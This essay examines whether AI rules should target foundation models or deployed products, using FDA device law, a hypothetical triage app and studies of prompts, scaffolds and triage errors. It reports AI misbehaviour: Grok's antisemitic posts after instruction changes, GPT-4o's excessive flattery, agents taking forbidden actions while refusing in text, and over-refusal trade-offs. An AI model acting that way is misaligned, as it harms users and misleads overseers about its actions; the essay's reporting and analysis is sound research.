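# Regulating deployed AI systems and their wrappers rather than the underlying models

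## The parts of an AI product and how medical software is regulated

Most AI products combine a foundation model with other software. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which companies can build many different products, such as a coding assistant and an app that advises patients. The model and the finished product often come from different companies. Lawmakers must choose whether to regulate the model, whatever is later built on it, or the finished product. Medical regulators have long overseen finished products. For more than a decade, they have treated some software as a medical device in its own right and judged it by the purpose for which its maker offers it.

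### Model, wrapper and deployed system

A product's wrapper is everything it adds around the model. The wrapper usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software sends to the model with every conversation. It may also include documents that the software looks up and passes to the model, tools such as a search engine, filters on inputs and outputs, fixed rules, the interface and checks by human staff. The deployed system is the model and the wrapper together, as configured and offered for use.

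The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes much the same distinction. Under *Recital 97*, models are "essential components of AI systems" but need further parts, such as a user interface, before they become systems. By the same reasoning, the European Commission says that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, will typically count as a system because it usually has an interface.

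There is less agreement on where the model stops. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model, many of which described a model only by its relation to a system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, or weights) and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

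Sun and colleagues applied the definition to the parts of a typical language model product. The weights belong to the model. A stored system prompt and a database of documents for retrieval belong to the system, since neither contains trained parameters. Filters are harder to classify, because a company can write one as a list of rules or train one that has its own parameters. Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own examples, changes the model's parameters, so a product maker that fine-tunes is altering the model, not just the wrapper.

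Courts and regulators have already had to deal with this boundary. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI app, of producing obscene material. The court found that parts of the app outside the model had elicited the behaviour, so it held the app's developers at fault rather than the model's. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. Service resumed after OpenAI added disclosure mechanisms. That remedy applied to the service, but the data may well have stayed in the model.

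The model developer trains and supplies the foundation model. The system maker builds the deployed system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses it. One company can hold more than one of these roles. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, notes that some makers of AI devices might develop their own models while others build on a third party's, which can make it hard for both the maker and the regulator to know how the model works. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own model into its own product must meet the obligations for both models and systems.

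A hypothetical symptom-triage app illustrates the division. It asks people about their symptoms and advises them how urgently to seek care. The company that makes it has no model of its own, so the app sends each message to another company's foundation model through a programming interface and displays the reply. The maker has added a system prompt with instructions for questioning patients, a fixed rule that sends any conversation mentioning a listed symptom, such as chest pain, to a nurse, and a chat screen. A hospital that offers the app to its patients is the deployer. The app handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 2,000 of them (2%) are emergencies. If it failed to recognise one emergency in a hundred, it would miss 20 a month.

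The nurse rule is ordinary code that the app's maker fully controls. The maker does not have that control over the model, which the model's developer may be able to adjust or replace without changing the app's own software.

### What a law can target

A law on AI can regulate the model, the deployed system, the use or the company. Rules on the model apply to trained models with certain properties. For example, SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Rules on the deployed system, such as medical device law, apply to a finished product and the company that puts it on the market. Rules on use govern what people may do with AI, whoever built it. Rules on the company apply to a developer as an organisation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this approach for the largest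 developers.

Rules on models are attractive partly because they can have a simple trigger. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the computing power used in training as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and as strongly correlated with what a given type of model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capabilities and risks now also come from the software around the model and from the computing power used to run it. This is one of the main arguments for regulating systems too.

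They present the familiar debate as a choice between regulating models and regulating uses, and they count the EU AI Act as regulation of uses. The Act does define one large group of high-risk AI by field of use, such as employment, education and migration, but much of the compliance work for products in that group falls to the companies that build them. System rules and use rules overlap in this way because both depend on what a product is for. System rules govern how a company builds and maintains the product, while use rules govern what anyone may do with it.

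For the triage app, a system rule might require the maker to test the app before release and to check after every update that the nurse rule still works. A use rule might forbid an insurer from refusing payment because the app had advised a patient to stay at home. The maker could break the system rule even if every hospital used the app sensibly, and a flawless app would not prevent the insurer from breaking the use rule.

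### US device law in outline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. US law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, "including any component, part, or accessory", intended for use in the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, among other purposes. Whether a product is a device therefore depends partly on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. If the label adds that the scalpel is for making incisions in the cornea, that narrower indication also affects how the FDA classifies it. A maker can also convey an indication orally during a sale.

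The same reasoning can distinguish two products that share a foundation model. A general chatbot and the triage app may run on identical weights, but if the chatbot's maker doesn't offer it for a medical purpose, only the triage app has one. To this extent, device law already regulates deployed systems, because the agency classifies products that have a purpose, and a foundation model on its own may not have one.

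The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, with more controls on the riskier classes. The table below draws on the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*.

| Class | Risk | Controls | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | General controls | Exempt from review in most cases, otherwise 510(k) |
| II | Moderate | General controls, plus special controls where they exist | 510(k) in most cases |
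| III | Highest: devices that sustain life, are implants, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury | General controls and premarket approval | PMA |

General controls apply to every class of device. Companies must register their facilities, list their devices with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and label their products properly, unless a regulation exempts them. Registration does not mean FDA approval. About 74% of Class I devices do not need a 510(k).

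In a 510(k), named after a section of the statute, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance in tests. Premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, involves no predicate. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use.

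A third route, the De Novo request, is for novel devices of low or moderate risk. According to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, device types that were not on the market before 1976 fall into Class III automatically, "regardless of the risk they pose". In a De Novo request, the maker asks the FDA to place the device in Class I or II instead. Generative AI makes this route more important, since a product that talks freely with patients may have no obvious predicate. If the triage app had none, its maker would have to choose between a De Novo request and a PMA.

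Device law also governs how companies design their products. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management in device companies. Makers of Class II and Class III devices, and of some in Class I, must follow the standard's requirements for design and development. They therefore need a controlled design process as well as good test results, and for software that changes often the process requirement may prove the more useful of the two.

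This regulation was developed for physical objects, and at first it covered software mainly as a part of them, like the program inside a pacemaker. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* distinguishes software that is a medical device on its own from software that is part of a device and software used to manufacture or maintain one. Software as a medical device (SaMD) has a medical purpose and achieves it "without being part of a hardware medical device". It can run on an ordinary computer or across a network, so there may be no medical hardware for a regulator to classify. According to the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, health care decisions increasingly rely on its output. In 2013 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators, set up a working group chaired by the FDA, which agreed on common definitions, a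 way of categorising risk, and principles for quality management and clinical evaluation.

Regulators thus chose to regulate the program with a medical purpose rather than the general-purpose computer it runs on. A foundation model is only partly comparable to that computer, because the model generates the triage advice itself rather than executing what someone else has programmed.

The European counterpart is the Medical Device Regulation. *SaMD Regulatory Guide* (Chen, 2026) lists its Rule 11 among the main rules for medical software. A separate regulation covers in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. Under the interpretation in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, AI in medical devices will probably have to satisfy the AI Act as well. The Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been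 published*), under amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, on risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, AI agents and device master files. A model developer could use a master file to give the FDA confidential information, which device makers could refer to with permission. The FDA broadly based its approach to evaluation on how the medical profession trains and assesses doctors.

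The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model alone, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For the triage app, it would evaluate the other company's model together with the system prompt, the nurse rule and the chat screen.

On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the paper as a request for early input that "does not represent draft or final guidance". It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses or would need new powers. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks the ideas for design and premarket review fit within existing processes but the controls after sale may require new authority. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty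 before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If Lenz is right, the FDA might have the power to relax its review but not to require the monitoring meant to make up for it.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026 and drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA still planned to develop a policy in early November, when Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported on the responses. Device lawyers at the law firm Covington warn in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. They point to AI devices in general, for which the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years after that. In the meantime, companies had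 to infer the FDA's position from its decisions on individual products. The first predetermined change control plans, which let a maker carry out listed changes without a new submission, appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

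## Why the wrapper matters to safety

The FDA's discussion paper would have the agency evaluate the final device rather than the foundation model alone. That makes sense only if the software around a model can change how safe the product is. Researchers have argued over the size of this effect, and several teams have measured it since 2025.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. This text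 is ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

They reason the same way about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of giving no help. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. In both cases, the attacker withholds the information that would reveal the purpose and doesn't need to bypass the model's safety training. A stricter model would refuse more harmless requests.

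Two months later, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with many of their points but not with the blanket claim. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that each case calls for a careful choice between them.

The example of phishing supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a request for a persuasive email need not show what the email is for. Child sexual abuse material is an example in favour of O'Keefe's argument. It is harmful whoever asks for it and whatever they do with it, so a model needs no context to refuse correctly. A developer that trains its model to refuse therefore gives some protection to every product built on that model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this exception, and another for memorised copyrighted text.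 Intimate images made without consent are a harder case, because a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. But Narayanan and Kapoor still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because far less is lost than by blocking all emails. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much is lost when a model refuses every request of a given kind.

Their essay supports rules on deployed systems less directly than its title suggests. They prefer to counter phishing with email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which are separate from both the model and the product that wrote the email. A wrapper can help when its maker knows something about the users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or institutional affiliation, so that a working biologist could get an answer that the system would withhold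 from an unverified user.

The essay is also mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude people's overreliance on flawed models for medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense. That kind of overreliance is the triage app's main danger, so the case for looking beyond the model in such products has to rest on evidence about how people and software behave together.

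### Medical advice from models and from people using them

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything else, usually a search engine. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

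Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

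In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

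Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024 with models that are now well out of date, and their participants were imagining symptoms rather than feeling them. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exam questions are weak evidence that they have closed the gap, because the tested models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how people fared when using them.

Results also depend on who the user is. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for students without one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial among working clinicians, covering 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help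 and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. The tasks differed too much to compare the results directly, but an app for patients and an app for doctors would need separate evidence even if they shared a model.

### Experiments that change only the wrapper

Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI email assistants that decide for themselves whether to follow the links in a message. The test used 11 models, 10 system prompts and 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, let through under 1% of the phishing emails with a prompt that stressed security and 97% with a prompt that stressed efficiency. But the security prompt also blocked 57% of the legitimate emails, averaged over the 11 models.

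A more specific prompt, which told the model to check whether an email's links led to the sender's own domain, did much better. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails while blocking 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But it caught only 30.1% of phishing emails whose senders had registered a matching domain. The low rate of false alarms also depended on the test set, in which nearly all the legitimate emails had matching domains. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails with links to other sites, such as shared documents, the model blocked 72.

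The answer format a product requires can matter as much as its instructions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health product and found that in 51.6% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors had judged necessary. Their test required the product to answer with one of four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that this format had caused many of the errors. They gave each of five models the same asthma emergency 25 times with the letters and 25 times without. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every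 time in both formats.

This doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health, which the team could not test because OpenAI had not released it in their region. With the original study's prompts, GPT-5.2 was right every time on the two emergencies that the team rechecked, but Claude Opus 4.6 was often wrong. The finding still matters for product design, because the maker of a triage app might well want a one-letter urgency code, which software can process more easily than a paragraph. With some models, that choice alone could cause the app to miss emergencies.

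A model with tools can act as well as write, which makes safety harder to ensure. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools for work in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then made requests that the rules of those fields forbid. Changing a few sentences in the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden action by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. In some runs the model refused in writing but had already taken the forbidden action, so a filter that checked only the text would have missed it. Adding software that blocked forbidden actions and removed personal data from what the tools returned made the systems safer without improving the models. All six leaked less information, although they attempted the forbidden actions just as often.

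Some wrapper changes affect safety much more than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits each task among several calls to the model, lowered the average by 7.3 points. That scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options, so part of the fall may reflect a changed question rather than a less safe model.

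Averages also hid large differences between models. On questions measuring sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the task-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across models, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, against 15.1% for the choice of test. But the maker of a single product has one model and one scaffold, and an average over other combinations is a poor guide to how that pair will behave.

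### What instructions do not fix

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that careful instructions can make up for a weak model. Gupta and Tanwisuth sent the same safe and unsafe requests to 13 models under many different system prompts. A prompt can make a model refuse more unsafe requests either by helping it tell them from safe ones or by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

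Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The model's ability to tell the requests apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and its response criterion, which falls as the model becomes readier to refuse, is

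c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its d′ is about 2.56 and its c is 0. If a stricter prompt raises those shares to 96% and 21%, c falls to about −0.47 but d′ is still about 2.56, so the model refuses more requests without getting better at telling unsafe ones from safe ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that most of their prompts worked like that stricter prompt. d′ depended mainly on the model, while the type of prompt had a small effect on d′ and a much larger one on c. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models than for the three leading commercial ones, which they tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) suggests a mechanism. In 17 models, safety instructions barely altered the internal computation, whereas instructions about persona or format altered it deeply. That would fit Litvak's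 results, in which the prompts with the most extreme effects gave the assistant a persona.

This is good evidence for O'Keefe's position. If the result carries over from refusals to medical advice, the maker of the triage app can instruct the model to send more people to hospital, but instructions alone may not make it much better at telling a heart attack from indigestion. Litvak's domain check is a partial counterexample, because it caught more phishing with fewer false alarms. It worked by pointing the model to one specific clue, and it failed when that clue was misleading.

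### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI described it as "independent of the underlying language model".

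According to a post from Grok's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (2025), xAI ran experiments on Grok's instructions and traced the failure to three lines. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Together, by this account, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. If so, a few sentences of ordinary text caused the failure, and examining the model's weights would not have revealed them.

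One reason for caution about this explanation is that xAI had just launched a new model, Grok 4, and so had an interest in placing the fault elsewhere. Before xAI published it, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4. She said in the Associated Press story carried as Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that a fix would probably require retraining. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts but very little about its training, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out.

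The company's account is also incomplete. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and another model with the same instructions might only have been rude. Even if only the wrapper changed, the model's training probably influenced how it responded. Changes to a model can also cause failures, as when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it excessively flattering. An investigator would need access to both the model and the wrapper to work out the cause of either failure.

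### The triage app's miss rate

The triage app shows why testing the parts separately is not enough. Suppose the model alone misses 5% of the app's 2,000 monthly emergencies, or 100 a month, which would be a good result by current standards. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports under-triage rates on high-risk respiratory questions of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1, based on only 50 answers per model.

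The nurse rule then gives some of the missed patients a second chance. If it catches 80% of the emergencies that the model misses, and the nurse recognises every emergency that arrives, 20 remain:

system's miss rate = model's miss rate × share of those misses that the rule also misses = 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%

The second factor in this calculation, the rule's failure rate on the emergencies the model misses, is easy to get wrong because it may be much higher than the rule's failure rate on emergencies in general. A patient having a heart attack might write that an elephant is sitting on their chest. The model may classify this as a joke, and a rule that searches for "chest pain" will not match it. If the model and the rule tend to fail on the same unusual wording, the rule might catch only 30% of the model's misses. The app would then miss 70 emergencies a month, or 3.5%.

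The rule could have the same overall score in both versions of the app:

| | Rule catches 80% of the model's misses | Rule catches 30% of the model's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a month | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed by the model alone | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the rule, out of all 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Caught by the rule, out of the model's 100 misses | 80 | 30 |
| Missed by the whole system | 20 (1%) | 70 (3.5%) |

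A laboratory that tested the model and the rule separately would report 5% and 80% for both versions. The rule fails on 400 emergencies, which could include all of the model's 100 misses or none of them, so a system with these two scores could miss anywhere from 0% to 5% of emergencies. The asthma experiment suggests that even the model's 5% holds only for a particular prompt and answer format.

Safeguards can fail in the cases that matter most. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which summarises the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, reports that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described a specific plan to harm themselves. An average across all the scenarios could have hidden this difference.

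### Where regulators can act

Some authors favour rules on products or uses for the more practical reason that governments can enforce them. John deVadoss, a software industry technologist, argues that weights are easy to copy, so limits on a model do little once its weights are circulating. He adds that limits on publishing weights may breach US constitutional protection of speech, and that regulators can reach products at the points where people use them and money changes hands.

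The argument about copying is strong for models whose weights anyone can download. It is weaker for the triage app, because the app's model runs on its developer's servers and a regulator could find that developer as easily as it could find the app's maker. The speech argument is unsettled, since US appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech, but weights are numbers produced by training and courts might treat them differently. The point about users and money applies well to the triage app, whose maker needs hospitals as customers, but not to a criminal who runs a copied model at home and sells nothing.

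In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) cites as precedent that lawmakers regulated the browsers and websites people used but left the internet's basic protocols alone. Similarly, they punish a person who attacks someone with a hammer but don't prescribe how to make hammers. Perault also argues that rules on model development would favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance while start-ups can't. He wrote this for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has a financial interest in lighter rules for them.

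Perault's argument gives only limited support to a regime like device law. He mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection against whoever breaks them, which would create few new duties for system makers. Medicine is also an exception to the history he describes, because the FDA regulates how companies make scalpels as well as what the scalpels are for.

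In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) objects to relying on tests before release because an AI system may receive almost any task, work in settings that nobody foresaw and use tools that did not exist when a regulator certified it. Stoica would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in real use. He is a Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for building AI, and Arena, which ranks AI models. He could gain from lighter rules before release and from greater demand for evaluation afterwards.

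Stoica's objection applies to deployed systems as well as to models. He criticises the EU AI Act because its rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on assessment before sale, and the FDA's premarket review has the same emphasis. The objection is weaker when a product has a narrow purpose. The triage app does one job with a fixed set of parts, so its maker can test a much larger share of the situations in which it will be used than the developer of a general-purpose model can.

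## Deciding which systems are covered and how risky they are

A regulator of products must decide which products it covers and how much to demand of each. It can't base either decision on the foundation model, since products with very different purposes can share the same model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper as saying that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency therefore starts from what a product is for.

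### What intended use brings in and leaves out

A medical purpose does not always make software a regulated device in the United States. In 2016 Congress removed some software for clinicians from the device definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks older, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

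1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostics, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

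The triage app fails the third condition because it advises patients. If its maker sold a version to nurses on a telephone advice line, with the reasons for each recommendation on the screen, that version might meet all four conditions, even though the model and the callers' symptoms would be the same. This is because the exclusion relies on the nurse to catch the software's mistakes. The US health secretary can still return an excluded function to FDA oversight after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

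The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some other software that meets the definition of a device, a practice called enforcement discretion. In 2022 the agency treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific answer rather than a list of options. It now intends to use enforcement discretion for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

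The FDA also updated its policy on wellness products in January 2026. Low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device if its purpose is unrelated to disease. If the software links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA uses its discretion not to enforce device rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The new policy can also cover sensors that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin, if the readings are "intended solely for wellness uses", as quoted in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. A watch could therefore show the same kind of reading as a regulated monitor but not be subject to device rules, because its maker intends it only for wellness.

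*The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomes the lighter rules and points out that the FDA still reviews riskier software, such as the contraception app Natural Cycles. It also mentions Google's MedGemma 1.5, a model for analysing medical scans, which is exempt from FDA scrutiny because it counts as a research and development product rather than a clinical tool. A scan-reading product for hospitals built on MedGemma would fail the first of the four conditions, so it would count as a device even though MedGemma itself does not.

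### The FDA's two-axis grid

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative AI function on two axes, how independently it acts and how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. A function may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack, or it may give information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. It may also act under a health professional's supervision, or act alone.

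Three of the examples below come from the FDA's paper. The triage app's placement is based on another FDA example, advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain.

| Function | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information that directs action | Limited |
| Triage app tells a patient with chest pain how urgently to seek care | Gives information that directs action | Severe |
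| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower than for stroke treatment |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

The table does not settle some comparisons, such as whether the triage app, which only gives advice but could make fatal mistakes, is riskier than the antibiotic prescriber, which acts alone but treats a milder illness. Covington's lawyers note that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny systems in each region of the grid would face, or how the grid relates to the three device classes.

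Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability of harm and its severity. As a function becomes more independent, oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the output is wrong:

expected harm = chance of a wrong output × chance that someone acts on it × severity of the harm

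The grid covers the second and third factors. The first depends on the product, and the maker has to measure it by testing. An accurate triage app and an inaccurate one would therefore have the same place on the grid.

A maker can't lower its product's risk level by adding "talk to your doctor". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "should". Suppose the triage app tells someone that their chest pain is probably heartburn and will pass, then adds that they should talk to their doctor. If they believe the first part, they have a reason to stay at home. If they are having a heart attack, the added advice is also wrong, because they need an ambulance.

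A user's questions can also change during a conversation. A user might ask what causes chest pain, then describe their own, then ask whether it can wait until Monday. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations as well as single replies.

For products that tell people how urgently to seek care, the agency counts harm from advice that is too urgent as well as from advice that is not urgent enough. The triage app's maker therefore couldn't make it safe simply by sending more people to hospital. The app has 98,000 non-emergency conversations a month. If it wrongly sent 5% of those people to hospital, it would cause 4,900 needless visits, more than twice the number of real emergencies. Hall Render lists anxiety, unnecessary care, strain on resources and loss of trust among the possible results.

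Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may also rate functions for patients as riskier than those for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to any such presumption and asks the FDA to look at what happens between the output and the clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. An app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. This distinction is sensible, but it gives little reason to rate the triage app as less risky, because its users mostly decide what to do without anyone checking the advice. The Oxford study by Bean and colleagues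 also suggests that people without medical training get much less from a model than its own test scores imply.

The Chamber accepts the FDA's view of disclaimers but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product. It also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage makers to design around the boundaries rather than the actual risk. In the triage app, for example, "Go to hospital now" is more directive than "some people with these symptoms go to hospital", but it is also the better message for someone having a heart attack. If the vaguer message brought much lighter duties, the maker would have a reason to make the app worse. Requirements that rise gradually with risk, as the Chamber recommends, would weaken that incentive but not remove it.

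### When the maker disclaims a medical purpose

The grid applies only to functions that are already devices, and Covington's lawyers point out that the FDA does not say which generative AI functions count as devices. This leaves it unclear whether the grid covers general chatbots, which can give much the same advice as the triage app.

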